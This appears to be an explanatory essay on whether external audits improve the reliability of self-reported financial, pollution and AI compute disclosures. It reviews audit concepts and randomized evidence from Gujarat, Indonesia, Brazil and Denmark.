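# Does external audit make self-reported financial and compute disclosures more reliable?

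## What an external audit is and how it could make a self-report more accurate

A self-report is a statement that an organisation publishes about itself, such as a company's annual accounts, a political party's list of donors, or an AI developer's document about how it trained a model and what the model can do. The organisation also holds the records behind the statement, so outside readers usually cannot check it. In an external audit, someone outside the organisation examines the self-report and states a conclusion. Most countries require large companies to have an audit every year. Many also require audits of political parties, though the rules differ a good deal. Audits of AI developers are new and mostly voluntary.

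AI developers report training compute, which has no counterpart in financial accounts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can be calculated from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, or estimated roughly from the size of the model and the amount of data it trained on.

The auditor may be a private firm, which the audited organisation normally pays, or a public audit office. A public audit office is a state body, independent of government, that audits public money. It may also be called a court of audit or a supreme audit institution. In some countries the office is a court. Its members are judges with authority over the officials who must account to it, according to *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a standard that INTOSAI, the international organisation of public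 audit offices, issues for its members.

INTOSAI separates two jobs that an auditor can do. In an attestation engagement, the organisation measures something and presents the result, and the auditor gathers evidence on that result, for example by checking a political party's donation list against its receipts. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring, for example by running new tests on an AI model, whatever the developer has published about it. Such tests show whether the developer's report is true only if someone compares their results with the report.

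### Misstatement, materiality and assurance

An auditor looks for misstatements, which are false figures or claims in a self-report, or omissions that make the report misleading. The term has a narrower meaning for company accounts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard, defines a misstatement as a difference between how an item is reported and how the accounting rules require it to be reported, whether the cause is fraud or error. The auditor therefore needs a rule that determines the correct figure. Accountants have spent a long time writing such rules for revenue and debt, but there are far fewer for a developer's claim that its model is safe.

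Auditors work to a level of materiality, the size above which a misstatement would change a reader's decision. IAASA does not hold them responsible for finding misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole. Small errors can be material when added together, and INTOSAI points out that a small item can also be material because of what it is. If a political party has an income of 10 million, voters might not care about a 2,000 error in its stationery budget but might care a great deal about 2,000 from a donor legally barred from giving.

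Auditors call the level of confidence in their conclusion assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states that, in their opinion, the accounts are right in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on fewer checks, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report was wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake the weaker wording for the stronger. An auditor who disagrees with particular items, or could not get enough evidence on them, gives a qualified opinion. If the misstatements are both material and pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If the gaps in the evidence are that serious, the auditor disclaims, or gives no opinion.

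Even reasonable assurance leaves some audit risk, which is the chance that an auditor passes accounts containing a material misstatement. This risk depends on how likely the accounts were to contain a misstatement before the audit, and on how likely the auditor's checks are to miss it. Some auditors multiply these two probabilities when they plan their work. Suppose an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%. If half of all accounts are materially wrong, the checks can miss at most one misstatement in ten. If only one set of accounts in ten is wrong, the checks can miss half of the misstatements and still meet the target. An auditor who trusts a client too much at the start will therefore check too little, while believing that the standard has been met.

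### Four ways an audit could work

An audit can improve a self-report through deterrence, even if the auditor finds nothing. An organisation that expects a check, and fears the result, has a reason to write an honest report in the first place.

When an auditor finds an error in a draft report, the organisation can correct it before publication. INTOSAI tells auditors to discuss preliminary findings with the audited body to confirm that they are valid, which gives the organisation a chance to make such corrections. For honest mistakes, this is probably the most useful thing an audit does. Outsiders rarely see these corrections, because the final accounts seldom show which numbers changed because of the audit.

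If the organisation refuses to correct the report, or has already published it, the auditor can still expose the misstatement. Exposure does not correct the original report, but readers learn not to rely on it, a regulator may impose a fine, and other organisations may be deterred from making similar misstatements.

An audit can also let honest organisations show that their reports are honest. Readers who cannot tell honest organisations from dishonest ones will discount what both publish, which gives the honest ones a reason to pay for a check. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, apply this argument to companies. Where managers know more about their own honesty than investors do, a costly audit by a credible firm can signal honesty or limit what a dishonest manager can conceal. They observe that companies often replace a competent local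 accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. That fits the argument, but pressure from the banks handling the sale would also explain it. The early tests they review were inconclusive. In one test of 51 listed companies that moved between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones, share prices shifted in the predicted direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

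Having an audit is a signal only when the organisation chose to have one. Where the law requires everyone to be audited, only who the auditor is or what opinion it gives can set one organisation apart from another.

### DeAngelo's account of audit quality

Whether an audit makes a self-report more accurate depends mostly on the auditor both finding errors and reporting them, which require quite different qualities. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of discovering a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered. An auditor who finds 90% of misstatements and reports 10% of those therefore does no better on this measure than one who finds 10% and reports 90% of those, since each reports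 9% of all misstatements.

An auditor needs skill, effort and access to records, systems, premises and staff to discover a misstatement. Reporting it also requires independence, which means freedom from any interest, above all in pay and reappointment, that would discourage the auditor from doing so. A private auditor's independence is under strain from the start because the organisation that the report might harm is also the customer.

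DeAngelo thought that larger audit firms would be under less of this strain. As Simunic and Stein retell the argument, auditing a new client is expensive but gets cheaper as the auditor learns the business. Firms competing for the client therefore bid below cost in the first year and recover the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those fees if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over it. But an auditor caught covering up for one client may lose the others as well. Suppose each client is worth 50,000 in future surplus. A firm that stays silent for one client protects 50,000, but it risks 100,000 if it has three clients and almost 15 million if it has 300.

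Simunic and Stein doubted two parts of this argument. They wrote that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and that the link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach was very vague. The second objection seems right. A firm with more to lose has more reason to report a breach, and perhaps to look harder for one, but it may still lack the skill or access needed to find it. The argument does not apply to a public audit office, because it does not compete for a party's business and cannot lose it, so the fee would not be its reason for failing to report a breach.

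### A worked example: the hidden donation

DeAngelo's two probabilities can be put to work on deterrence. Suppose a party gains G = 100,000 by leaving a donation out of its accounts. If the donation comes to light, the party loses the gain and pays a fine F = 300,000. Write p for the chance of exposure. Hiding brings in G with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p, so it pays on average as long as

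(1 − p) × G > p × F, which is the same as p < G / (G + F).

Here the threshold is 100,000 / 400,000, or 25%. A party that cares only about money hides the donation if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

A missing donation is exposed only if somebody audits the accounts, the auditor discovers the omission, and the auditor reports it. With a 50% chance of an audit, a 60% chance of discovery and a 70% chance of a report, the chance of exposure, p, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, and hiding the donation is worthwhile. If the chance of a report rises to 90%, p becomes 27% and hiding it is no longer worthwhile.

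| Chance of an audit | Chance of discovery | Chance of a report | Chance of exposure | Average result of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% | +16,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% | −8,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% | −12,000 |
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 18% | +28,000 |

The bottom row matters most when a law makes audits compulsory. It shows that a guaranteed audit by an auditor who seldom reports what they find deters less than a 50% chance of an audit by one who usually does. Legislators could also raise the fine without changing how auditors report. With a 21% chance of exposure, hiding loses money on average if the fine is above roughly 376,000.

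Real parties do not know these probabilities, and they fear scandal as well as fines. They also differ, so a small change in the chance of exposure would change the behavior of only some of them. The probabilities still multiply, however, so a low one at any step makes the product low.

The example also shows a conflict between correction and deterrence. If the auditor spots the missing donation in the draft, the party adds it, and nothing further happens, the party is no worse off than if it had been honest all along. Hiding a donation is then worth trying whenever the chance of discovery is below 100%. Quiet correction is as lenient on deliberate omissions as on honest mistakes, unless the auditor also has to report what the draft left out.

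The same probabilities determine how much a reader can learn from a clean opinion. Simunic and Stein treat an auditor's credibility as the power of a statistical test, which shifts the reader's estimate of how likely the report is to be wrong. If 20 of 100 audited reports are false, and the auditor discovers 60% of the false ones and reports 70% of those it discovers, it flags 8.4 false reports on average. The other 11.6 receive a clean opinion along with the 80 true reports. The chance that a report with a clean opinion is false is therefore almost 13%, down from 20% before the audit, which is a useful reduction but a smaller one than the word "audited" tends to suggest.

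### Accuracy and completeness

A report is accurate if what it contains is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Auditors have strong tools for testing accuracy, such as random sampling. If 5% of the entries in a long list of donations are false and an auditor draws 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one false entry. This holds however long the list is, so an auditor can test a huge ledger at a reasonable cost.

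If only 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 60 will include one of them less than half the time, and the auditor needs about 300 entries to bring the chance back to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If the auditor misses four in ten forged receipts, the 95% chance of detecting one drops to about 84%.

An auditor who checks only the donations a party recorded will not find one it left out, even by checking every entry. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from outside evidence, such as bank statements, the donor's own books, or posters and advertisements that someone must have paid for, and check whether the list includes the matching items. The party's bank statements will also miss some donations, such as when a supporter pays the printer directly. Similarly, checking the training runs on an AI developer's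 list does not reveal a run that the developer left off.

IAASA acknowledges that managers may withhold information, deliberately or not, so the auditor cannot be certain that it is complete, even after carrying out procedures designed to check. An auditor of company accounts has no power of search and no training in authenticating documents. According to IAASA, these limits matter most for certain subjects, including fraud by senior management, dealings with related parties and breaches of the law. A concealed donation may well involve more than one of these. Most of the misstatements in party accounts that voters would care about are probably omissions, so we can learn little about them from evidence that audits improve arithmetic or remove false entries.

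### Why reliability is hard to measure

To judge whether audits make reports more reliable, we need to know how many reports were false, and an audit alone cannot provide that number. Suppose a public audit office finds misstatements in 8 of 100 party accounts one year and in 16 the next. The number of false accounts may have doubled from 20 to 40 while the office caught 40% of them each year, or it may have stayed at 20 while the share the office caught rose from 40% to 80%. The published figures would be the same in either case. A year without findings is no easier to interpret, because it could mean that the audit deterred every misstatement or that the auditor was unable to detect any.

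The true figure has to come from another source. Sometimes researchers can use a backcheck, which is a second measurement by someone else, as they did to test pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For past accounts, there may be nothing left to measure again, so researchers have to devise another method.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the share of corporate frauds that normally comes to light. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies until the scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers all had reasons to examine their books. The paper compares how often frauds surfaced at former Andersen clients and at other companies, counting only frauds that began before the end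 of November 2001, when nobody could have foreseen this scrutiny. If the scrutiny had exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the rate at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients would be the share normally detected. It surely missed some, so this ratio is if anything too high.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that one-third of fraud is detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From this they infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit fraud in an average year, most of it undetected. The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies to support this assumption, but if it is wrong, more fraud is detected in normal times than they estimate. They acknowledge using "fraud" loosely, since the cases ended in settlements and no court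 established intent. The estimated detection rate ranges from 29% to 52% depending on which kind of misconduct they count.

Another approach is to judge the auditor's work instead of the accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sends experienced former auditors to review selected audits. Aobdia uses their findings to measure audit quality and argues that they separate the quality of the audit from the quality of the client's original accounts, which most other measures mix together, because the inspectors assess only whether the audit team did its job. However, an inspection finding does not show that any published figure was wrong, since an auditor's opinion can still be correct if the auditor skipped a required test on a correct balance.

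This may be why the measures differ so much. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) contrast the inspectors' deficiency rate of 46%, which the PCAOB's chair had called "unacceptably high", with their own finding that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. They estimate that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, which are companies' corrections to earlier accounts, is about 2.5 basis points (0.025%) of the market's annual average value. This small figure reflects only misstatements that were disclosed, and if Dyck and colleagues are even roughly right, many never are.

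Researchers have not agreed on a definition of audit quality, either. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, names two definitions as the most cited, DeAngelo's and a later one from DeFond and Zhang's *A review of archival auditing research* (2014). The later one defines a better audit as one that gives greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. This is closer to what a reader of accounts wants, but it is harder to apply because, as DeFond and Zhang stress, the quality of an audit is hard to separate from the quality of the company's own reporting. A company with clean books has little to fear from a strict auditor and may well hire one, while a company with something to hide will look for a lenient one. Differences between the accounts of strict and lenient auditors' clients therefore reflect the companies at least as much as the auditors. A fair comparison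 needs organisations that had no say in who audited them or whether they were audited at all.

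## Experiments that assigned audits at random

If chance decides which organisations are audited, or which auditor they get, honest and dishonest organisations fall about evenly into each group, so a large difference that appears later probably comes from the audit. Researchers have used random assignment to study audits of factories in India, road projects in Indonesian villages, municipalities in Brazil and taxpayers in Denmark. These studies are the best evidence on what audits cause, but only some of the researchers measured whether a report was true. Others measured corruption or tax evasion, which are related to inaccurate reporting but not the same.

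### Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined whether these reports were true, and whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

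Under the old system, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed none, but it thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements and filled in figures for them anyway.

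Working with the regulator, the researchers listed 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to fall under the audit rule. They assigned half of them at random to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. They later learned that some plants were exempt and removed these from both groups by the same criteria. This left 473 plants, 233 in the reformed system and 240 in the old one.

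Under the reform, each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges carried out backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but got no warning of the visit. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

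Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants were not told that anyone might repeat their readings, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. The visits let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The researchers gave priority to old-system plants whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the plants visited were not a purely random sample.

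Under the old system, auditors most often reported readings just below the legal limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. For suspended particulate matter (fine dust and soot), they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% of all plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Backchecks found that 59% of plants were over the limit.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
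|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average audit reading minus average backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

The standard deviation in the bottom row measures how widely pollution readings spread around their average. Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by almost a third of a standard deviation, and the reform removed nearly 70% of that understatement. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Even with random assignment, central pay, backchecks and a bonus, some auditors reported too many plants just below the limit.

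Part of the gap under the old system might exist because plants really were cleaner on the day of the audit. Auditors made appointments, so a plant could switch on its filters for the visit, whereas backcheckers arrived unannounced. Duflo and colleagues expected temporary cleaning to be more common, if anything, under the reform, which would make the reform look less effective than it was. Temporary cleaning also does not explain why so many readings landed just below the limit, or why plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of the measurements.

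The reform changed how individual audit firms reported, so its effect did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did so in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, those for reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. In the same comparison for the gap between audits and backchecks, the estimated effect is in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditors already had the skill to discover excess pollution, and the reform made them more willing to take the measurements and report what they found.

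#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

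The share of readings within the legal limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the plants the regulator punished most often. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reporting therefore changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely.

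#### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Each plant in the reformed group got every reform, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each reform separately. The reforms also probably depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work. Even with backchecks, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to stay lenient. A randomly assigned auditor will not measure much if the fee is below the cost of measuring.

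The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. At the beginning of the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old-system plants, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not withhold it from a random group, so anything else that changed for the reformed plants at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence counts against the simple explanation that auditors became more honest because they were better off. A firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was auditing, yet it reported differently on the two groups.

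The regulator later adopted part of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the regulator decided in January 2015 to assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked. 3ie does not mention central payment or a bonus for accuracy in its account of the new rules. If plants still pay their auditors under those rules, we cannot tell from the experiment how well the arrangement works.

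#### From pollution readings to accounts

The experiment studied pollution audits rather than financial ones. The auditors' work was closer to direct reporting than to attestation, because the plants had published no claims for them to test. The experiment therefore directly showed only that changing the terms on which auditors worked made them more truthful. It seems reasonable to expect that truthful auditors would also make accounts more accurate, but the experiment did not test this.

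Backchecks are also easier for pollution readings than for financial accounts. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later, using the same equipment and a fixed procedure. A second auditor could recount a company's stock or ask a bank to confirm a balance, but might reasonably disagree with the first about how much of an unpaid debt the company will recover. A bonus for matching the second auditor's estimate could then reward agreement more than accuracy.

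Finally, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit report in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change that. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old system, the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones. A truthful auditor cannot correct a report that is never filed, so the completeness problem applies to whole reports as well as single entries.

### Indonesia: raising the chance of an audit to certainty

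*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically around $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers, then reported the price and quantity of everything it had paid for. The report had to account for the entire grant, so if someone stole part of the money, the report had to list sand, rock or labour that the village had not bought.

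Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's development audit agency. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts where every village in the study learned, before construction began, that it would be audited for certain. These subdistricts contained 283 of the villages, and the other 325 kept the usual odds. He chose whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages talk to one another, and a village without an audit might otherwise have feared one too. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials risked public shame and faced a remote chance of prosecution.

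Olken estimated the cost of each road himself instead of relying on the auditors. He sent engineers to dig ten small holes at random points in each road and measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so he also had four short test roads built from measured loads to see how much would normally disappear. The correction for these losses is an estimate, so the difference between the two groups of villages is more reliable than the level of missing money in either.

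About 28% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that were certain to be audited. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. One of his estimates for the road alone is only 4.8 points, but it effectively drops about a quarter of the groups within which he randomly assigned audits. Overall, he estimates that the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight points, or 30% of what was missing in the other villages.

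By this measure, the audits made the villages' accounts more accurate. The villages seem to have achieved this by spending more on their roads rather than by claiming less, although the breakdown is too imprecise to be certain. They learned of the audit before they had spent anything, so they could make their future reports true by buying the materials. A company that learns in January that auditors will examine last year's accounts has already spent the money, so it can only change what it reports.

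The improvement came from deterrence. Olken's engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Some villages were also audited during construction, when problems could still be corrected, but they did no better than the villages that had only been warned.

#### What the village auditors missed

The prices in the villages' reports were almost exactly right, and all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. An auditor can check the price of gravel by asking another supplier, but has to dig up the road to measure how much was used. The villages that cheated did so where it was harder to check, so an audit of prices alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

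The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, mostly poor paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had broken the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked some receipts. Villages with better scores for administration had less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relation to missing money. Neither the administrative nor the physical findings were usually enough to prove theft.

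In the deterrence model, announcing an audit raises the chance of an audit but doesn't change the chance that the auditor discovers a problem, the chance that it is reported, or the penalty. This may explain why almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. Olken also found a larger effect where the village head would face re-election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure. His estimates suggest that making an audit certain would reduce missing spending to about 6% in those villages.

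Some officials may have switched to benefits that the auditors did not examine. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely. In all, 30% of surveyed households had such work. Officials may have hired relatives instead of stealing, or because they trusted them to do the job well. Olken leans towards the first explanation but does not consider it proven.

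Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In randomly chosen villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. On average, missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on Olken's experiment by separating the villages that were certain to be audited from those that weren't. Monitoring by villagers greatly reduced missing spending where an audit wasn't certain, but had no effect where it was. They argue that people make less effort to monitor when they expect an auditor to do it. If so, adding an audit can weaken other checks on the same accounts, and its net benefit depends on how good those checks were.

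### Brazil: municipal audits by lottery

Brazil has run a random audit programme on a much larger scale. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, known as the CGU, began choosing municipalities in public draws held alongside the national lottery. The CGU belongs to the federal government, so it is not a public audit office in the strict sense, but it is independent of the municipalities it audits. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each municipality, examines how it used federal money over the previous three or four years, and inspects public works. The CGU then publishes the findings online. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*

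In the earliest of the main studies, Ferraz and Finan used the random choice of municipalities to study how the timing of exposure affected votes (EGAP, *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*). The CGU audited 669 municipalities between May 2003 and July 2005, some before the 2004 local elections and some after. According to Avis and colleagues, voters rewarded good mayors and punished bad ones when the audit came before the vote. The study did not measure the accuracy of any account, but it shows that exposure can lose a politician votes even without a fine.

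Avis and colleagues tested whether an audit reduces later corruption. Because the CGU drew some municipalities more than once, they could compare municipalities undergoing their first audit with ones that had been audited before. Both groups had faced the same odds in the lottery. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit also made later legal action 20% more likely. In municipalities with local media, an additional audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors had learned that the risk was real.

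Unlike the studies in Gujarat and Indonesia, this one had no second measurement of corruption and relied on the CGU's own reports. This does not by itself bias the comparison, since the same kind of audit team examined both groups and should miss a similar share of corruption in each. The comparison would be biased if mayors used their first audit to learn how to hide corruption from the next one. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they could observe only the corruption that auditors detected.

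The study found no reduction in mismanagement, meaning irregularities that do not amount to corruption. I would have expected a reduction if audits mainly taught officials to keep better records. Mayors seem to have responded to the threat of punishment. In the paper's model, expected legal costs account for 72% of the fall in corruption. That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, while the estimate of the fall itself, 8%, comes directly from the lottery.

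Avis and colleagues report on another experiment, studied by Zamboni and Litschig (2015), in which the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised the chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. This experiment also measured how officials spent money, and the improvement followed a warning of audits that most of the municipalities would not receive.

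### Denmark: income that someone else reports

A tax return is a self-report, although the taxpayer does not publish it. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of Danish taxpayers (42,784 of them, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

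The first year's audits found little evasion on income that a third party also reported to the tax authority, as employers do with wages. The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The overall rate was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. If these rates apply to shares of total income, about 2% of income went untaxed through evasion, and nearly nine-tenths of that was income that only the taxpayer had reported.

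These figures come from tax audits, so they count only the evasion that auditors found. The rate for self-reported income is more likely too low than too high, because cash that leaves no record is hard to trace even in a thorough audit. Auditors could also miss wages that an employer and a worker had agreed to hide.

The experiment assigned audits at random, but it did not randomize which people had their income reported by a third party. The random sample makes 0.3% and 37% good estimates for Danish taxpayers as a whole. However, people with self-reported income often run their own businesses and may differ from employees in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that third-party reporting caused the entire difference. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold would be hard to explain by personality alone. Kleven and his co-authors conclude that most people comply more because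 they are unable to cheat than because they are unwilling to.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) assigned the audits and threatening letters at random. Being audited substantially raised people's self-reported income the following year. The letters also raised it, and by more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. As in Brazil, people changed their behavior when they revised their estimate of the risk.

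### Auditor pay, audit probability and third-party data

The table shows what chance decided in each main experiment and how close the outcome comes to the accuracy of a self-report.

| Study | What chance decided | Who established the truth | What the outcome was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Old or reformed audit system | Engineering colleges that repeated the readings | Accuracy of the auditor's report | False compliance fell from 29% of readings to about 5% |
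| Olken | Usual odds or a certain audit | Engineers, suppliers and workers | Gap between the village's accounts and the real cost | Missing spending fell from about 28% to 19% |
| Avis and colleagues | Whether a municipality had an earlier audit | The government's auditors | Corruption | 8% lower after an earlier audit |
| Kleven and colleagues | An earlier audit, and a letter threatening one | Tax auditors | Income that taxpayers declared | Higher after either an audit or a letter |

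Only the Gujarat experiment changed how auditors earned their money. It gives strong evidence that auditors can slant their reports when the client chooses and pays them, and that combining independent assignment, adequate pay and backchecks can largely stop this. It gives little reason to think higher pay alone would do so. Reforms that stop factories or AI developers from paying their auditors directly should therefore also arrange for someone to check the auditors' work.

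Assigning a new auditor every year would also be more expensive for financial accounts than for pollution readings, because a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. That would save money but give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly. The Gujarat reform lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

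The evidence on audit probability is broader, covering Indonesian villages, Brazilian municipalities and Danish taxpayers. All three groups behaved better when an audit became more likely, or when they had reason to think it was. Raising the probability by 96 percentage points cut missing spending by about 30% in Indonesia, while raising it by 20 points cut purchasing problems by about 20% in Brazil. One possible explanation is that the first increase in risk matters more than later ones, but the effects are hard to compare because the two studies measured different things in countries with different courts and penalties.

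Where an audit is already certain every year, the only chances left to raise are that it finds a false claim and that the finding is reported. The Indonesian results suggest that auditors should put any extra effort into items that are expensive to check, because the false claims were there. Unannounced checks on a few items might also deter more false claims than a predictable review of the same receipts every year, although none of these experiments compared the two.

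Third-party data could help reveal omissions, but it is much less useful when the third party gains from the same omission. A tax authority that receives an employer's records knows that a wage exists before it reads the worker's return. The employer usually wants to record wages as a business cost, so its interests differ from those of a worker who wants to hide them. A donor's own declaration could similarly be used to check a political party's donation list, but the donor and the party may both want to keep a donation secret.

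Indonesian workers offer a smaller example of independent information. In villages where Olken's invitations raised attendance at the meetings, missing spending on labour fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing spending on materials did not change. Olken suggests that workers had a personal reason to ask about wages they had reportedly been paid, whereas no individual lost money directly from missing materials spending.

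None of these researchers randomly assigned organisations to have their published accounts audited or not, then compared how many misstatements remained in each group. The Gujarat study compared two kinds of audit, and even the Indonesian villages in the comparison group had a small chance of being audited. Nor did any of the researchers test auditors on accounts where the correct figure depends largely on judgement. Governments rarely choose at random which companies must have an audit, so researchers studying company accounts usually have to wait for a change in the law.

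## Company accounts before and after audit rules changed

When a government changes which companies must have an audit, researchers can treat the change somewhat like an experiment. Suppose a country exempts mid-sized companies, and the share of them filing wrong accounts rises from 4% to 6%, while the share among slightly larger companies, which still need an audit, rises from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect of the exemption is the difference between the two increases, which is one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule change.

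An exemption lets companies drop the audit but doesn't force them to. If half of the exempt companies drop it and nothing changes for the rest, a one-percentage-point rise in the error rate across the whole group means a two-point rise among those that dropped it. Researchers often compare companies that kept the audit with those that dropped it instead, but the companies chose whether to keep it, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect errors. Suppose audits have no effect, and well-run companies file wrong accounts 2% of the time while badly run ones do so 6% of the time. If 80% of the companies with an audit are well run, but only 40% of those without one are, the error rates will be 2.8% and 4.4%, and audits will appear to prevent more than a third of errors.

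The bias can also make audits look less effective than they are. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2014), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, followed 6,274 newly exempt British companies for three years. Companies were more likely to keep buying audits if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital or had more potential for conflict between owners, managers and lenders. A risky company may have worse accounts than average even after an auditor has improved them.

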